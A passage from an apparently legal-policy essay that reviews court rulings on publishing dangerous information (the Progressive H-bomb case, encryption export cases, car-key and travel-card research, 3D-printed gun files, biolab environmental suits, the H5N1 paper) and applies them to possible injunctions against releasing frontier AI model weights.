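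The government's local prosecutor, Frank Tuerkheimer, doubted the case almost from the start. He told an interviewer for the Dane County Bar Association in Wisconsin that the passages officials had marked as secret included things he had learned as a teenager. He spent a weekend in a university physics library copying published material, including an official Indian publication, and sent it to the Justice Department, which narrowed its claims. He also urged the attorney general to drop the case. A neutral expert could have found the same material just as quickly and told Judge Warren about it.

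Bethe's position softened too. Ray Kidder, a weapons designer who supported publication, wrote to him during the lawsuit, and Morland (2002) published their letters in *The 1979 Bethe*. Bethe still thought secrecy was a useful first line of defence, because French scientists had taken years to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. But he granted that the publicity gave other countries a reason to consider the weapon, even if the article never appeared. In his last note he accepted that Kidder was right about two published sources, which Kidder took to mean that the secret had been public for years.

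Neither man's letters reached the court. In May, Bethe wrote that without the lawsuit "we might even come to some agreement on middle ground in the end". They had narrowed their differences by post in about four months, while the injunction stayed in force. Warren might have learned more from a joint statement than from their separate sworn statements.

That spring a researcher found two weapons reports on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, where officials had mistakenly made them available for several years. Both sides agreed that one of the reports contained everything the government had called the essential secret. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, and in June, in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, he refused. He couldn't tell whether foreign scientists or spies had read the reports, and he held that a mistaken release didn't legally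 put them in the public domain. His ruling decided the reports' legal status without establishing whether the injunction still kept the information from anyone, which the government should have had to prove.

Some of the evidence against the magazine was also secret. Morland and the editors refused security clearances, which would have required them to promise not to publish, so they couldn't attend the closed hearings. Their lawyers accepted clearances but couldn't tell their clients what they heard.

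The injunction applied only to the magazine's side. On 16 September, a Madison newspaper published a letter from Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby and had worked out his own design. The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported that the government dropped its cases against the magazine and the student newspaper the next day. The injunction had lasted almost six months.

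Morland's article appeared in November, and there is no public evidence that any country built a weapon with its help. Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc* that Warren's opinion remains a precedent for later decisions about classified information. The precedent is weak because no appeal court reviewed the opinion.

The outcome doesn't prove that nuclear secrecy is pointless. The Wisconsin Project's *Seminal Issues as Viewed through the Lens of The Progressive Case* argues that the problem is now keeping bomb information from getting out, and mentions that Libya had bought a workable design. Libya got it from a smuggling network, and an injunction against a magazine could not have stopped that sale.

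### Ciphers

In the early 1990s, American export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. People needed a State Department licence to send it abroad or post it where foreigners could download it. Officials feared that foreign governments and criminals would use ciphers that American intelligence agencies couldn't break.

In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn tested the export rules by asking the State Department whether he could export a book on cryptography that printed the source code of several ciphers. The department said yes, but it refused when he asked about a floppy disk containing the same code. It had a reason to treat them differently, since a disk saves the reader days of typing and correcting, but a foreign intelligence service could easily have paid someone to type the code. In 1996 a federal judge in Washington dismissed most of Karn's case because Congress had barred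 judges from reviewing what was on the weapons list. He rejected the free-speech claim without deciding how much the disk added to the danger.

The State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, publish Snuffle, a short encryption program he had written, without a licence. Rozenshtein (2024) writes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the department at first refused permission for his academic paper as well. Bernstein sued, and in 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech. She compared it to mathematical and musical notation, and found the licensing system an unlawful prior restraint.

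In 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed by two votes to one. The majority said cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as economists use graphs. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a way to control a computer. The full court then decided to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, so it has no legal force.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court said the government could still regulate what the code does if it showed that the harms were real and that its rules would materially reduce them. The court sent the case back to the trial judge, who never had to apply that test.

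Software companies lobbied against the controls for years, while foreign firms sold strong ciphers anyway. In 1998 a nonprofit that supported Bernstein's case built a machine for under $250,000 that broke the government's standard cipher in less than three days. In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had taken over the controls, let people post encryption source code online if they notified the government. This gave Bernstein and Junger most of what they wanted before the courts had finished with their cases.

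Criminals use strong encryption, as officials predicted, but so do banks, hospitals and online shops. The old export rules also did lasting damage that no judge in the 1990s had weighed. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many secure websites into using the deliberately weak ciphers that companies had built to satisfy those rules.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), by contrast, the Second Circuit upheld an order that barred a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that the program was partly speech, but reasoned that the order targeted what the program did and not what it expressed. Other people had already copied the program to many websites, and some printed it on T-shirts.

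### Travel cards and car keys

The cipher cases were about tools that protect people. Research on security flaws is a harder case because the same information can help owners fix the flaws and help thieves exploit them.

NXP, a Dutch chip maker, sold a chip that many transport systems used in their travel cards, including London's Oyster card. In 2008, researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands worked out the chip's secret cipher by studying the hardware, and found that the cipher was weak. They told the Dutch government and NXP in March and planned to publish in October. NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop them.

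In July the judge refused to ban publication. European human rights law allows such a ban only if a democratic society needs it, and he thought the public had a strong interest in knowing about a faulty security product. He reasoned that any damage to NXP came from selling a flawed chip, not from an article describing the flaws. He didn't need to follow the mathematics, because NXP didn't deny that the chip was weak. The researchers published on schedule. London began issuing cards with a stronger chip within about two years, although replacing the old ones took much longer. Three weeks after the Dutch ruling, the Boston subway began an unsuccessful attempt to silence three MIT students about similar cards.

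Two of the Radboud researchers, Flavio Garcia and Roel Verdult, then studied a car-key chip that controls whether the engine can start, used by Volkswagen and many other manufacturers. They found serious weaknesses, told the chip's maker about nine months before publication, and planned to present a paper in August 2013. Volkswagen asked the High Court in London to stop them from publishing the chip's secret algorithm. The company would have accepted a paper without the algorithm, but the researchers refused to leave it out because other scientists couldn't then have checked their results.

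Mr Justice Birss, a former patent barrister with a science degree, was better prepared than most judges to follow the argument. He granted a temporary injunction in June 2013. He accepted that academic free speech has high value but weighed it against "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". The outcome depended largely on where the algorithm had come from. The researchers had extracted it from a program for locksmiths, on sale since 2009. Birss thought the program's makers had probably obtained the algorithm improperly and that the researchers should have realised this. In the Dutch case, by contrast, the researchers had taken apart chips that anyone could buy.

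A judge is well equipped to decide whether someone obtained a secret honestly, but that has little to do with whether publication would help thieves. The injunction bound only the academics. A car thief could still buy the locksmiths' program, and Birss explained in his public judgment that it contained the algorithm. After two years of negotiation, the academics published the paper in August 2015 with one sentence removed. Manufacturers could use that time to change new cars, but millions of existing cars needed new hardware, and their owners went two more years without knowing about the weakness.

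### Printable guns

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, who ran a Texas group called Defense Distributed, posted files for making a mostly plastic pistol on a 3D printer. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. Then the State Department warned him that he might need an export licence, and he took the files down. Copies stayed on file-sharing sites.

Wilson sued in 2015 and asked for a preliminary injunction that would let him publish while the case continued. The trial court refused, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that wrongly keeping the files offline would only delay Wilson, while wrongly letting him post them would permanently harm national security. It didn't decide whether the files were speech. Its reasoning is weaker for these files, which had been circulating for three years, than for a file that nobody else has.

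In 2018 the government reversed its position and settled with Wilson, agreeing to let him publish and paying nearly $40,000 towards his costs. Eight states and Washington DC sued in Seattle on 30 July to stop the permission, and Judge Robert Lasnik blocked it the next day. Wilson had posted the files on 27 July, and people had already downloaded them thousands of times.

Lasnik extended the order in August. He reasoned that it didn't silence Wilson completely, because Wilson could still send the files to people inside the United States by post or email. The next day Wilson started selling them by post. In 2019 Lasnik ruled for the states because the State Department had argued for years that publishing such files would harm national security and hadn't explained why it no longer thought so. He could establish this from the department's own papers, without assessing how well the guns worked.

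The states finally lost in 2021, when the Ninth Circuit held that Congress had barred judges from reviewing a decision to take items off the weapons list, much as it has barred review of most export-control orders. The Commerce Department's replacement rules still require a licence to post files that are ready for a printer. The danger was real, but orders against one man in Texas did very little to reduce it, because other designers released better guns in the meantime. Prosecutors say that a partly 3D-printed pistol killed an American insurance executive in New York in 2024.

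### How the rulings did

The last three columns of the table apply the three tests for AI cases to these rulings.

| Case | Effect on publication | Grasp of the facts | Information spread by the case | Did the order work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Papers, 1971 | Allowed | Good | None | No final order |
| *Progressive*, 1979 | Blocked | Poor; missed published sources | Serious; confirmed that the article was accurate | For six months, until others published |
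| Karn, 1996 | Ban left in place | Largely avoided the issue | None | Poorly; the printed code remained legal |
| Bernstein and Junger, 1996–2000 | Publishers largely won | Good | None | The rules changed first |
| NXP, 2008 | Allowed | Good | Little | No order |
| Volkswagen, 2013 | Blocked for two years | Good on the chip, weaker on what thieves could already buy | Some; pointed to the locksmiths' program | Against the academics only |
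| Defense Distributed, 2016 | Ban left in place | Mixed; gave little weight to existing copies | Publicity | Poorly |
| States' gun-file suits, 2018–2021 | Blocked for a time | Good on the government's reasons | Publicity | Poorly |

Judges who allowed publication have better scores, but the comparison is biased in their favor because a court that makes no order can't have its order ignored. In most of these disputes, someone else also had the information or could work it out. Hansen, for example, designed a bomb at home from public sources. Nobody could reproduce a frontier model's weights that way, because that would require the training data, the methods and enormous computing power.

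An injunction against publishing weights could therefore work much better than the one against *The Progressive* if the developer held the only copy, nobody stole it and no rival released a similar model. If the developer had already published the weights, the judge would be in the same position as Lasnik.

The government's worst predictions didn't come true in any of these cases, but that doesn't mean such predictions are always wrong. A country that reads about a hydrogen bomb still needs factories and years of testing to build one, while someone with the weights of a model that can find and exploit software flaws needs computing power, which anyone can rent. Judges have very little experience with published information that takes so little further work to use.

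### Are weights speech?

If model weights are speech, the heavy presumption against prior restraint might protect a developer who wants to publish them. No court appears to have decided this. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) still considered the question open in April, when they examined whether weights are functional or expressive in *Securing the Weights*.

Rozenshtein argues that there is no general right to publish weights. The Ninth Circuit protected source code in Bernstein's case because people use it to explain ideas to each other, and he says they don't use weights that way. A programmer can read a short program and see what it does, but even an expert learns almost nothing from reading billions of weights without running the model or analysing it by computer. He compares weights to object code, which the court carefully left out of its ruling.

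The ciphers in the Karn case fitted in a printed book that people could read and learn from. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each and printed in hexadecimal at 3,000 characters a page, would fill more than a million 500-page books, and nobody would learn anything by reading them.

Rozenshtein thinks weights don't count as speech merely because people can learn by studying them. He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who criticised the reasoning in Junger's case. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to teach them how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. Kerr argued that the reasoning in the case would also make robbing a bank speech about how to rob banks.

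Rozenshtein accepts some exceptions. People may have a right to use a model, just as the government couldn't ban the sale of a video game merely because nobody reads its object code. But most people use models over the internet and don't need the weights. Someone might also publish weights to protest AI regulation, but he thinks the government could still restrict their publication for an important reason unrelated to the message.

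The opposing case starts from the same cipher rulings. In 2024 comments to the Commerce Department, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned that courts might find that export controls on weights "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) also argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. Judge Patel had gone further than the appeal judges by suggesting that the First Amendment protects even object code as a language.

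Scientists exchange weights to study them, and the Supreme Court said in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about records of doctors' prescriptions, that creating and sharing information is speech. Rozenshtein replies that weights mainly control what a computer does, even if they also contain information about their training data. This is his strongest point against a general right to share weights, but it's weaker when the recipients are researchers. A judge could protect a laboratory that sends weights to another for study and still let the government restrict their public release.

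Most of the other free-speech arguments about AI concern what models write. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that a company expresses itself when it selects training data and sets guardrails. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said social media companies exercise editorial judgment when they choose what to show users. Paradis (2024) thinks the same ruling raises urgent questions about laws aimed at language models. Critics of SB 1047, California's vetoed AI bill, made similar objections and also complained that it would make weights harder to distribute. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, whose writers disagreed about the bill itself, called this criticism "quite weak".

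Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, take the opposite view from Barthold, arguing that a model has no intentions, so its answers aren't speech and users have no free-speech right to receive them. Even if that's correct, it doesn't decide whether publishing a model's weights is speech, because the person who publishes them does have intentions. Barthold's argument doesn't decide it either, because a tool can produce speech without being speech, as a printing press does. A law that singles out the tools of speech can still raise a First Amendment problem, however, and in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper.

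The closest court statement is also about outputs. A Florida mother sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with one of its chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she wasn't prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive it. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeal court reviewed her ruling. Judge Lin's 2026 decision for Anthropic protected the company's public criticism of the government, not its model.

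### What a judge would have to find

The answer matters because it sets how much the side that wants to stop publication has to prove.

| How the court treats weights | What it would require | Evidence that would matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Fully protected speech | Direct, immediate and irreparable harm, or something close to it | Proof that this model would soon cause grave damage |
| Partly speech, as in *Junger* and *Corley* | An important reason unrelated to the ideas, real harm, and a restriction that isn't much broader than necessary | Tests of the model, and what attackers could do without it |
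| Not speech | A reasonable basis for the rule | Little about the model itself |

Courts seem most likely to treat weights as partly speech, since judges have usually handled code that way. This approach suits a dual-use model fairly well, because the judge has to consider whether the restriction would reduce the harm, which Warren didn't ask about his injunction. The judge also has to look at narrower measures, such as a delay while software makers fix flaws in their software. But she would then need a forecast of what attackers could do with other models, and experts are least reliable on that kind of evidence.

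The First Amendment also limits injunctions won by private plaintiffs, because a judge's order is itself an act of government. In *Organization for a Better Austin v. Keefe* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down an injunction that an estate agent had won against leaflets criticising him. A developer could therefore raise a First Amendment defence if a nonprofit obtained an order to stop it from publishing model weights. That defence would be much weaker against an order to isolate a test environment or monitor the developer's agents, since neither would stop it from publishing anything.

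## Court rulings on dangerous biology

The judges who ruled on bomb designs and ciphers usually had to guess what publication would lead to. In disputes over engineered bacteria and deadly viruses, judges have mostly asked instead whether officials properly studied the danger before approving a project. When officials had not, judges told them to redo the study.

### The frost bacteria

Some common bacteria help ice form on leaves. In 1982 Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, two scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to spray crops with bacteria altered not to do this, hoping they would crowd out the natural kind. It would have been the first planned release of a genetically engineered organism outdoors. Berkeley received money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, so it needed NIH's permission. NIH had banned such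 releases in 1976. Two years later it let its director make exceptions, but it never wrote the standards he had suggested for granting them.

NIH's scientific advisers split seven to five over the first proposal. After the scientists cut the number of sites from six to one, the advisers approved the proposal 19 to 0, and the director agreed. In September 1983 several plaintiffs sued, including the Foundation on Economic Trends, run by Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against genetic engineering. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which the collider's critics later used in Hawaii.

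In May 1984, about a week before the spraying was due to start, Judge John Sirica of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*. He wrote that he wasn't "competent to address the host of scientific issues" and would decide only whether NIH had done the study that the law required. He found that it probably hadn't, so he stopped the experiment and barred NIH from approving any other outdoor release at the institutions it funded.

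The D.C. Circuit reviewed the same file in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). The obvious worry was that the bacteria would spread beyond the plot, a danger NIH had named in the 1970s in its only environmental impact statement on genetic engineering. Yet the only discussion of it in the record was one sentence in the advisers' minutes, stating that few living cells would travel and that natural processes would limit their survival. The adviser had copied that sentence almost word for word from the scientists' application. Nobody had considered what the surviving bacteria might do. The government thought it had merely failed to put its analysis in a document with the right title, but Judge J. Skelly Wright replied that the analysis itself was missing.

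The court kept the ban on the Berkeley experiment until NIH assessed it properly. It struck out the ban on all other releases because NIH might still assess each of those properly. The freeze on frontier AI that the nonprofits want is much closer to the second ban than to the first.

Judge George MacKinnon reluctantly agreed with the result. He could see why the advisers had voted unanimously, since very similar bacteria already lived in nature. He complained that the foundation had said nothing when NIH invited comments, and he feared that opponents of new technology would use environmental law just to delay it.

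By then the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was reviewing such tests too. The company Advanced Genetic Sciences applied for a permit to test similar bacteria on strawberries, and the foundation sued over that permit too. This time the agency had done its review, and the trial court upheld the permit, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). The EPA required a 15-metre-wide strip of bare soil around the plants, and sampling inside and outside the plot.

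The company sprayed its strawberries on 24 April 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests* reports that the spraying took less than 15 minutes, that vandals had already uprooted most of the plants, and that nearly a year later none of the predicted disasters had happened. Lindow's team began its own test on 29 April, almost three years after Sirica's order.

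The courts caused only part of that delay. *Pending and Potential Planned Introductions of Genetically Engineered Organisms*, a survey by Congress's technology office, also lists local opposition and, in the company's case, a dispute over unauthorised tests, for which the EPA fined it $13,000. The uneventful result suggests that the delay prevented little or nothing in this case, but it doesn't prove Sirica and Wright wrong, because they hadn't predicted any harm.

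### The Army's aerosol laboratory

Three months after the appeal ruling, Rifkin's foundation won again. The Army wanted to build a laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground, a base in the Utah desert, to test protective equipment against airborne germs and toxins. The laboratory would meet biosafety level 4, the strictest standard, which only four American laboratories met at the time. Congress had approved the money without a hearing or a vote.

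The Army said that it would work with the same germs as before, none of which absolutely required a laboratory of that standard. The plaintiffs, who included a retired Marine general living downwind, asked why the Army would then build one. They thought the Army would end up testing engineered germs to match the Soviet programme it kept describing to Congress.

In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Weinberger* (1985), Judge Joyce Hens Green of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia couldn't tell who was right. She couldn't order a study of the use that worried the plaintiffs most, work with engineered germs, because the record contained no proposal for it. The Supreme Court had held in 1981, in a case about Navy bunkers that could store nuclear weapons, that an agency has to assess only what it has proposed.

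The judge could still read the Army's assessment of the project it admitted to. The assessment described the laboratory for six pages but covered the environmental effects in one paragraph, which said that careful planning ruled out any risk. She called the assessment "clearly inadequate" and barred construction until the Army wrote a better one. She accepted that an accident was unlikely but said it could do irreparable harm. The Army had warned that delay could be "devastating", and she answered that the government controlled how quickly it produced an adequate assessment.

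The Army later wrote a full impact statement, then gave up its plan for biosafety level 4 because of strong public opposition in Utah. NEPA didn't require it to change the plan.

Green's difficulty over future uses would also arise with AI. A developer can say that it built a general-purpose model and has no plans for anyone to attack networks with it. A judge who assessed only the stated plans would miss the danger. It would be better to ask for tests of what the model can do.

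### Boston University's laboratory

The Boston litigation shows how long this approach can take. Boston University planned a seven-storey, level-4 laboratory in the South End, a crowded part of the city, for research on diseases such as Ebola. The project needed a state environmental certificate and NIH money, so its opponents could sue in two court systems. Residents sued in state court in 2005 and in federal court in 2006.

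In *Allen v. Boston Redevelopment Authority* (2007), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court unanimously held that the state had acted arbitrarily in accepting a university's report on an Ebola laboratory. The report had to describe a worst case, and the university chose a release of anthrax, which doesn't pass from person to person. The report didn't analyse the release of a contagious disease, and it didn't consider other sites, even though the state had specifically asked about them. The judges didn't need to be virologists to notice that contagion was missing. The lawyers Eliason and Richmond (2008), in *Supreme Judicial Court Finds MEPA Certification Arbitrary*, call the decision unusual because officials normally have so much discretion.

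Federal judge Patti Saris refused in October 2006 to stop construction of Boston University's biosafety lab because NIH was going to study worst cases too. The university's *Court Ruling Says Biosafety Lab Construction May Continue* gave four to six months as the expected time for those studies, but they took nearly six years.

At the state's request, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises governments on science, reviewed NIH's first draft study in November 2007 and found that it didn't assess the risks adequately. NIH then appointed a panel of outside experts to guide a new study, and the council's committee commented on the drafts. The final version, which appeared in 2012, covered 13 pathogens and compared the Boston site with a suburban one and a rural one. In January 2013 NIH concluded that the laboratory posed "minimal risk" to its neighbours, as Seligson (2013)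 reported for the university in *NEIDL a Step Closer to Wider Operation*. Saris upheld the study that September in *Allen v. National Institutes of Health* (2013), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts. The university didn't get its last permit for level-4 work until December 2017, nearly 13 years after the first lawsuit.

The two sides disagreed about who was to blame for the delay. The Conservation Law Foundation's *CLF Comment Letter to MEPA re BU Waiver Request* (2011) blames the university for twice failing to write an adequate report. That seems fair for the early years, though it doesn't explain why NIH needed until 2012. The ruling by the state's highest court added little delay. Justice Robert Cordy pointed out in a separate opinion that the university had been working on the missing studies since the trial judge ruled against it 15 months earlier.

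The experts checked whether the epidemic modelling was any good, which the judges couldn't have done. A judge can see that a report leaves out contagion, but can't assess hundreds of pages of modelling without help. Saris could rely partly on five years of criticism from independent scientists.

The courts were worse at protecting the choice of site. The building was 70 per cent complete when the state court ruled, according to The Scientist's *Another bump for Boston biolab* (2007). By 2012 NIH was comparing a finished building in Boston, which had cost about $200 million, with two sites that had no building. Green had stopped the Army before it spent its money, so that the assessment could still affect the decision.

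### The bird flu paper

In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, found that an altered form of the H5N1 bird flu virus could spread through the air between mammals. He wanted to publish the work in *Science*, an American journal. Other researchers could use the findings to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, but officials feared that someone could use them to make a weapon.

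The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to an American journal, because European Union rules on dual-use goods cover certain viruses and the technology for producing them. The rules exempt basic scientific research and information that is already public, and Fouchier thought his paper qualified. He first said that he would publish without a licence. According to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, he risked up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. He applied under protest, the government granted the licence in April 2012, and the paper appeared in June.

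Erasmus then sued over the principle. DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013) reported that a court in Haarlem ruled for the government in September 2013. The judges read the exemptions narrowly because the rules are meant to stop the spread of biological weapons, and they held that work with a practical aim, like Fouchier's, wasn't basic research.

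A judge can tell from a paper whether the research has a practical aim, but that has little to do with how dangerous it is. A discovery about how viruses work in general could help a weapon maker more than a practical study of one vaccine.

In July 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside on procedural grounds. Erasmus had applied for a licence and had held it since 2012, and the court didn't decide whether the paper had needed one. The Dutch government told parliament that the appeal court's decision left the licensing system in place and that export control doesn't in itself ban publication. A scientist with a similar paper today would still face the government's demand for a licence, without a final ruling on whether that demand was lawful.

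The licence requirement ensured that officials considered the paper before it was irreversibly published, and it delayed publication by only a few months. But no judge reviewed how well the officials had weighed the risk, because Fouchier had no reason to challenge a decision in his favour and people who thought the paper too dangerous weren't parties to the case.

### Ordering an assessment

In each of the American cases, a law required a study before the project went ahead. The judges checked whether the study addressed dangers that the officials or the project's purpose had already made obvious. If it didn't, they could halt the next irreversible step until someone wrote a better study, and then review that one leniently.

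This method suits a judge with little scientific training because a missing answer is easier to spot than a wrong one. Unlike the Florida judges, Wright didn't have to find a flaw in an experiment, because NIH itself had named the danger that its advisers then ignored. The method also gives the work to the people who know most, and they have a reason to finish quickly because the project can't proceed until they do.

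It has a serious limit, which is that the law requires officials to study a danger but not to do anything about it. The value of ordering a study is roughly

P(the danger is real) × P(the study finds it) × P(someone then acts) × L,

where L is the loss if nobody does. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a project would cause a $100 billion loss, and a study has an even chance of revealing the danger. If people would act on the finding half the time, the study is worth $500 million, so it justifies a delay that costs less than that. If they would act only one time in ten, it's worth $100 million. The figures are invented, but a judge who orders a study controls only the middle of this calculation. The people who act on it may be officials, the company's board, or voters, as in Utah.

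American courts have also become more cautious about these orders. Green presumed that a serious breach of NEPA justified an injunction, but the Supreme Court ended that presumption in *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010). Officials had not written an impact statement before approving alfalfa engineered to survive a weedkiller. A trial judge cancelled the approval and banned nearly all planting. The Supreme Court overturned the ban but left the approval cancelled, so farmers generally still had to wait until officials finished the statement and approved the crop again in 2011. In a 2025 case about a Utah railway, the Court told judges to defer more to agencies about what a study must cover. That same year, the White House withdrew the detailed regulations that Wright and Green had relied on.

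### Would it work for a model release?

NEPA would almost certainly not let a judge block the release of an AI model. The university in the frost case argued that the act binds only federal agencies, and Wright could stop its experiment only because the experiment needed NIH's approval. AI companies generally don't need federal approval to release a model, so a judge would have nothing to cancel. The government's current review of new models is voluntary, and Sirica refused to interfere with NIH's reviews of experiments that private companies submitted voluntarily.

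An export licence for a model would be a federal approval, but people sue to enforce the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) under the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress has largely exempted export control from that second act. The environmental study would also have to concern effects on the physical environment, which include a data centre's water use much more clearly than a wave of cyberattacks.

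State and European laws on AI come closer, because they do require developers to assess catastrophic risks.

| Law | Study required before release? | Who can enforce it? | Can anyone hold up the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEPA | Only if a federal agency must approve or fund the project | People with standing | A judge, by injunction or by cancelling the approval |
| SB 53 (California) | A summary of the developer's own risk assessment, due by the day of release | The attorney general, through fines of up to $1 million per violation | The law doesn't provide for it |
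| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | The attorney general, through fines | The law doesn't provide for it |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for the most powerful models | The European Commission | The Commission, which can restrict or withdraw a model |

SB 53 gives a judge the most to work with in the San Francisco suits. Suppose a company's published safety framework promises to test every new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, but its report on the latest model doesn't mention cyberattacks. A judge could compare the two documents as easily as Wright read the advisers' minutes. SB 53's fines wouldn't delay a release, but Bonta could argue that the breach is also an unlawful business practice under the UCL and ask the court to order the company to complete its assessment before making the model more widely available.

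The nonprofits might try the same argument. Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's fines, and the companies would argue that this bars private groups from suing over violations at all. But California courts have often let plaintiffs use the UCL to enforce laws they couldn't enforce directly, unless the legislature clearly meant to prevent it, so the question is open.

Timing is a bigger problem. A company can publish its report on the day it releases the model, so nobody outside can find a gap in it beforehand. With a hosted model, a judge could still order the company to restrict access while it fills the gap. With published weights, the report would come too late to help her. Sirica and Green could both read a public file before anything irreversible happened, because the government had announced its plans. A law requiring a few weeks between the report and the release of weights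 would give a judge the same chance.

SB 53 also lets the company set much of its own standard. The law lists subjects that a framework must cover, such as how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but leaves the methods and thresholds to the company. The company can also black out details to protect trade secrets or public safety, which is sometimes necessary. A judge could therefore find that a promised test was missing, but would struggle to find that a completed test was too weak.

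In the Boston case, the National Research Council provided the scientific judgment because the state had asked for a review and NIH had to answer it. California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. If a company did no outside testing and said so, its report could be complete and lawful but still wrong, and a judge who looked only for gaps would have no reason to stop the release.

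## Orders to halt, delay or force a release

A judge who finds that a company skipped a promised test, or broke some other rule, still has to decide what to order. If the company is about to publish a model's weights, she may have to decide before she knows whether it broke any rule.

### The test for a preliminary injunction

The federal test comes from a dispute about sonar. The Navy trains crews off southern California to find submarines with powerful pulses of sound, and environmental groups sued because the noise can injure whales and dolphins. A trial judge let the exercises continue under six restrictions, and the Navy challenged two of them. Chief Justice Roberts (2008), in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc*, listed what a plaintiff must show to get a preliminary injunction:

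- it is likely to win the case
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order
- the balance of hardship between the parties favours it
- the order is in the public interest

The groups lost on the last two points. The trial judge had dealt with both in one long sentence, while senior officers had explained in detail why crews couldn't train realistically under the restrictions. Roberts also gave weight to the Navy's 40 years of sonar use there, which meant this wasn't "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects". A plaintiff trying to stop the release of a frontier model can fairly reply that there is no such long experience with these models.

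Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, would have let judges grant an injunction on a lower probability of harm when the plaintiff is very likely to win. The Ninth Circuit has since kept some flexibility on the merits instead. A plaintiff there who raises only "serious questions" about the merits can still get an injunction if irreparable harm is likely and the hardships tip sharply in its favor.

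California's state courts use a true sliding scale for preliminary injunctions, so a grave threat can make up for a doubtful claim. In *Butt v. State of California* (1992), a school district ran out of money and planned to close its schools six weeks early. A judge ordered the state to keep them open, and the California Supreme Court agreed that he could. It also held that a plaintiff with no possibility of winning cannot get an injunction, however bad the harm.

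In August 2020, a San Francisco judge issued a preliminary injunction against Uber and Lyft's whole business model in California. At the request of the state's attorney general and three cities, he ordered the companies to stop treating their drivers there as contractors. An appeal court suspended the order, then upheld it in October, but voters changed the law in November before the order had any practical effect.

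### The cost of being wrong

Judges make these decisions on thin evidence, so some of them will be mistakes. Judge Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, recommended risking whichever mistake is likely to cost less. A maker of surgical staplers had cut off its distributor, and a trial judge had ordered it to honour the contract until trial. Posner upheld the order and wrote the test as a formula. The judge should grant the injunction if

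P × H_p > (1 − P) × H_d,

where P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, H_p is the irreparable harm from wrongly refusing the order, and H_d is the irreparable harm from wrongly granting it.

Suppose a nonprofit wants to stop a company from publishing the weights of a model that is good at finding software flaws. It has a 20 per cent chance of winning at trial. Wrongly refusing the order would cost $50 billion, and wrongly granting it would cost $2 billion. The expected cost of refusing is then

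0.2 × $50 billion = $10 billion,

and the expected cost of granting is

0.8 × $2 billion = $1.6 billion.

The formula favours the injunction by a wide margin, and would do so for any chance of winning above about 4 per cent.

P is the chance that the plaintiff is legally in the right. The chance of a disaster is already included in the $50 billion, which might stand for a 5 per cent chance that publication causes a $1 trillion loss. On those figures, a judge applying Winter would have to refuse the order, because the nonprofit isn't likely to win and the harm isn't likely to happen. The Ninth Circuit's softer version of the test might excuse the weak claim, but not the low chance of harm. A California state judge could grant the order on the same evidence.

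With a hosted model, the two tests would probably agree. The judge could close access after the trial, so a wrong refusal would do harm only until then. If the expected harm before trial were $3 billion, refusing would cost $0.6 billion and granting $1.6 billion, so the formula would also favour refusal. If the weights are published, a wrong refusal can't be undone, so the whole $50 billion counts. But the probability of harm may still be only 5 per cent, which isn't enough under Winter.

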